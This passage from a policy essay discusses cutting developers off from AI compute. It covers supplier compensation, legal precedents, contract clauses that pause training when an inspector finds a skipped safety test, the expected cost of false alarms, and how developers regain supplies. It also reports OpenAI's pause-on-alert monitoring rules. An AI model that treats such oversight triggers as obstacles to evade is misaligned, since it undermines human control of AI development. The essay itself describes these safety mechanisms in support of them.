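Compensation can make a supplier willing to take part in a cutoff that benefits the country but not the supplier. In the earlier example, the supplier would bear $15 billion of the cutoff's cost and expected only $1 billion of benefit, so it would need at least $14 billion to take part. A government that expected $40 billion of benefit and bore the remaining $5 billion of cost could pay the supplier anything less than $35 billion and still come out ahead.

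Compensating a supplier moves the loss to taxpayers without reducing it. The government then faces less opposition, because a supplier that expects payment has less reason to lobby or go to court.

The payment should cover only what the supplier cannot recover by renting to someone else. In the 30-month example, the old contract was worth $93 billion, but in a shortage the supplier lost only $17.7 billion. A government that paid the full contract price would overpay by about $75 billion. Full payment would also encourage suppliers to sign large contracts with developers they considered dangerous, since they would be paid either way.

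Companies that lose business because of a government order cannot count on the courts to compensate them. During the First World War, the US government requisitioned a steelmaker's output, and a company called Omnia lost a valuable contract to buy some of it. In 1923 the Supreme Court held that the government owed Omnia nothing, because it had taken the steel and not the contract. A customer that lost access to a model because of an order to the developer's suppliers could also go uncompensated. Suppliers have some protection, since the Defense Production Act shields companies from damages if obeying an order under the Act makes them break a contract.

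Congress can choose to pay anyway. In 2020 it provided $1.9 billion to help small American phone companies replace equipment from Huawei and ZTE. The approved costs came to about $5 billion, and Congress did not authorise the rest until December 2024. Officials could check the replacement costs from invoices. Compensation for an AI cutoff could similarly cover the cost of moving to another model, which is easier to verify than lost profit. If customers received the money before a cutoff and used it to test a fallback, the cutoff would also do less damage.

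### Triggers agreed in advance

Under its new monitoring rules, OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of its system detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work, even if nobody has proved that the model is dangerous.

A supply contract could work similarly. If an agreed inspector found that a developer had skipped a required safety test, the cloud firm would suspend the developer's training capacity but keep the developer's service to its customers running. Because the contract allowed this, the cloud firm would not be in breach and could keep its right to minimum payments. If a regulator required the same clause in every large contract, a developer could not escape it by switching suppliers.

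Automatic triggers suit partial cutoffs much better than full ones because a false alarm costs less when the cutoff is partial. Suppose that a developer commits a serious breach in 1 per cent of quarters, and that inspections catch 90 per cent of breaches but wrongly report a breach in 2 per cent of the other quarters. There would be about 2.2 false alarms for every real breach caught. If each false alarm led to a two-week halt, those 2.2 false alarms would together cost the sender about $340 million under the training ban in the earlier example, and at least $3.4 billion under a full cutoff, since its first weeks do the most damage.

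The agreement also needs to specify how the developer can get its supplies back. In September OpenAI said it would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and testing its systems further. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that slowing development should mean giving developers "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, not imposing a fixed delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Such a condition gives the developer a reason to fix the problem, whereas it could simply wait out a fixed delay.

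A developer's own promises are weaker than a contract or law because the developer can interpret or rewrite them itself. Forlini reports that OpenAI's safety framework had committed the company to pausing development of a model that reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. When OpenAI concluded in August that Astra might have reached that level, it paused many of the model's workloads but continued those that met stricter security rules. Anthropic removed its pause commitment. Changing a contract would at least require the supplier's consent, and changing a law would require the legislature's. But if one official can waive the penalty afterwards, as Trump did with ZTE, the developer still has reason to think it can negotiate its way out of the penalty.
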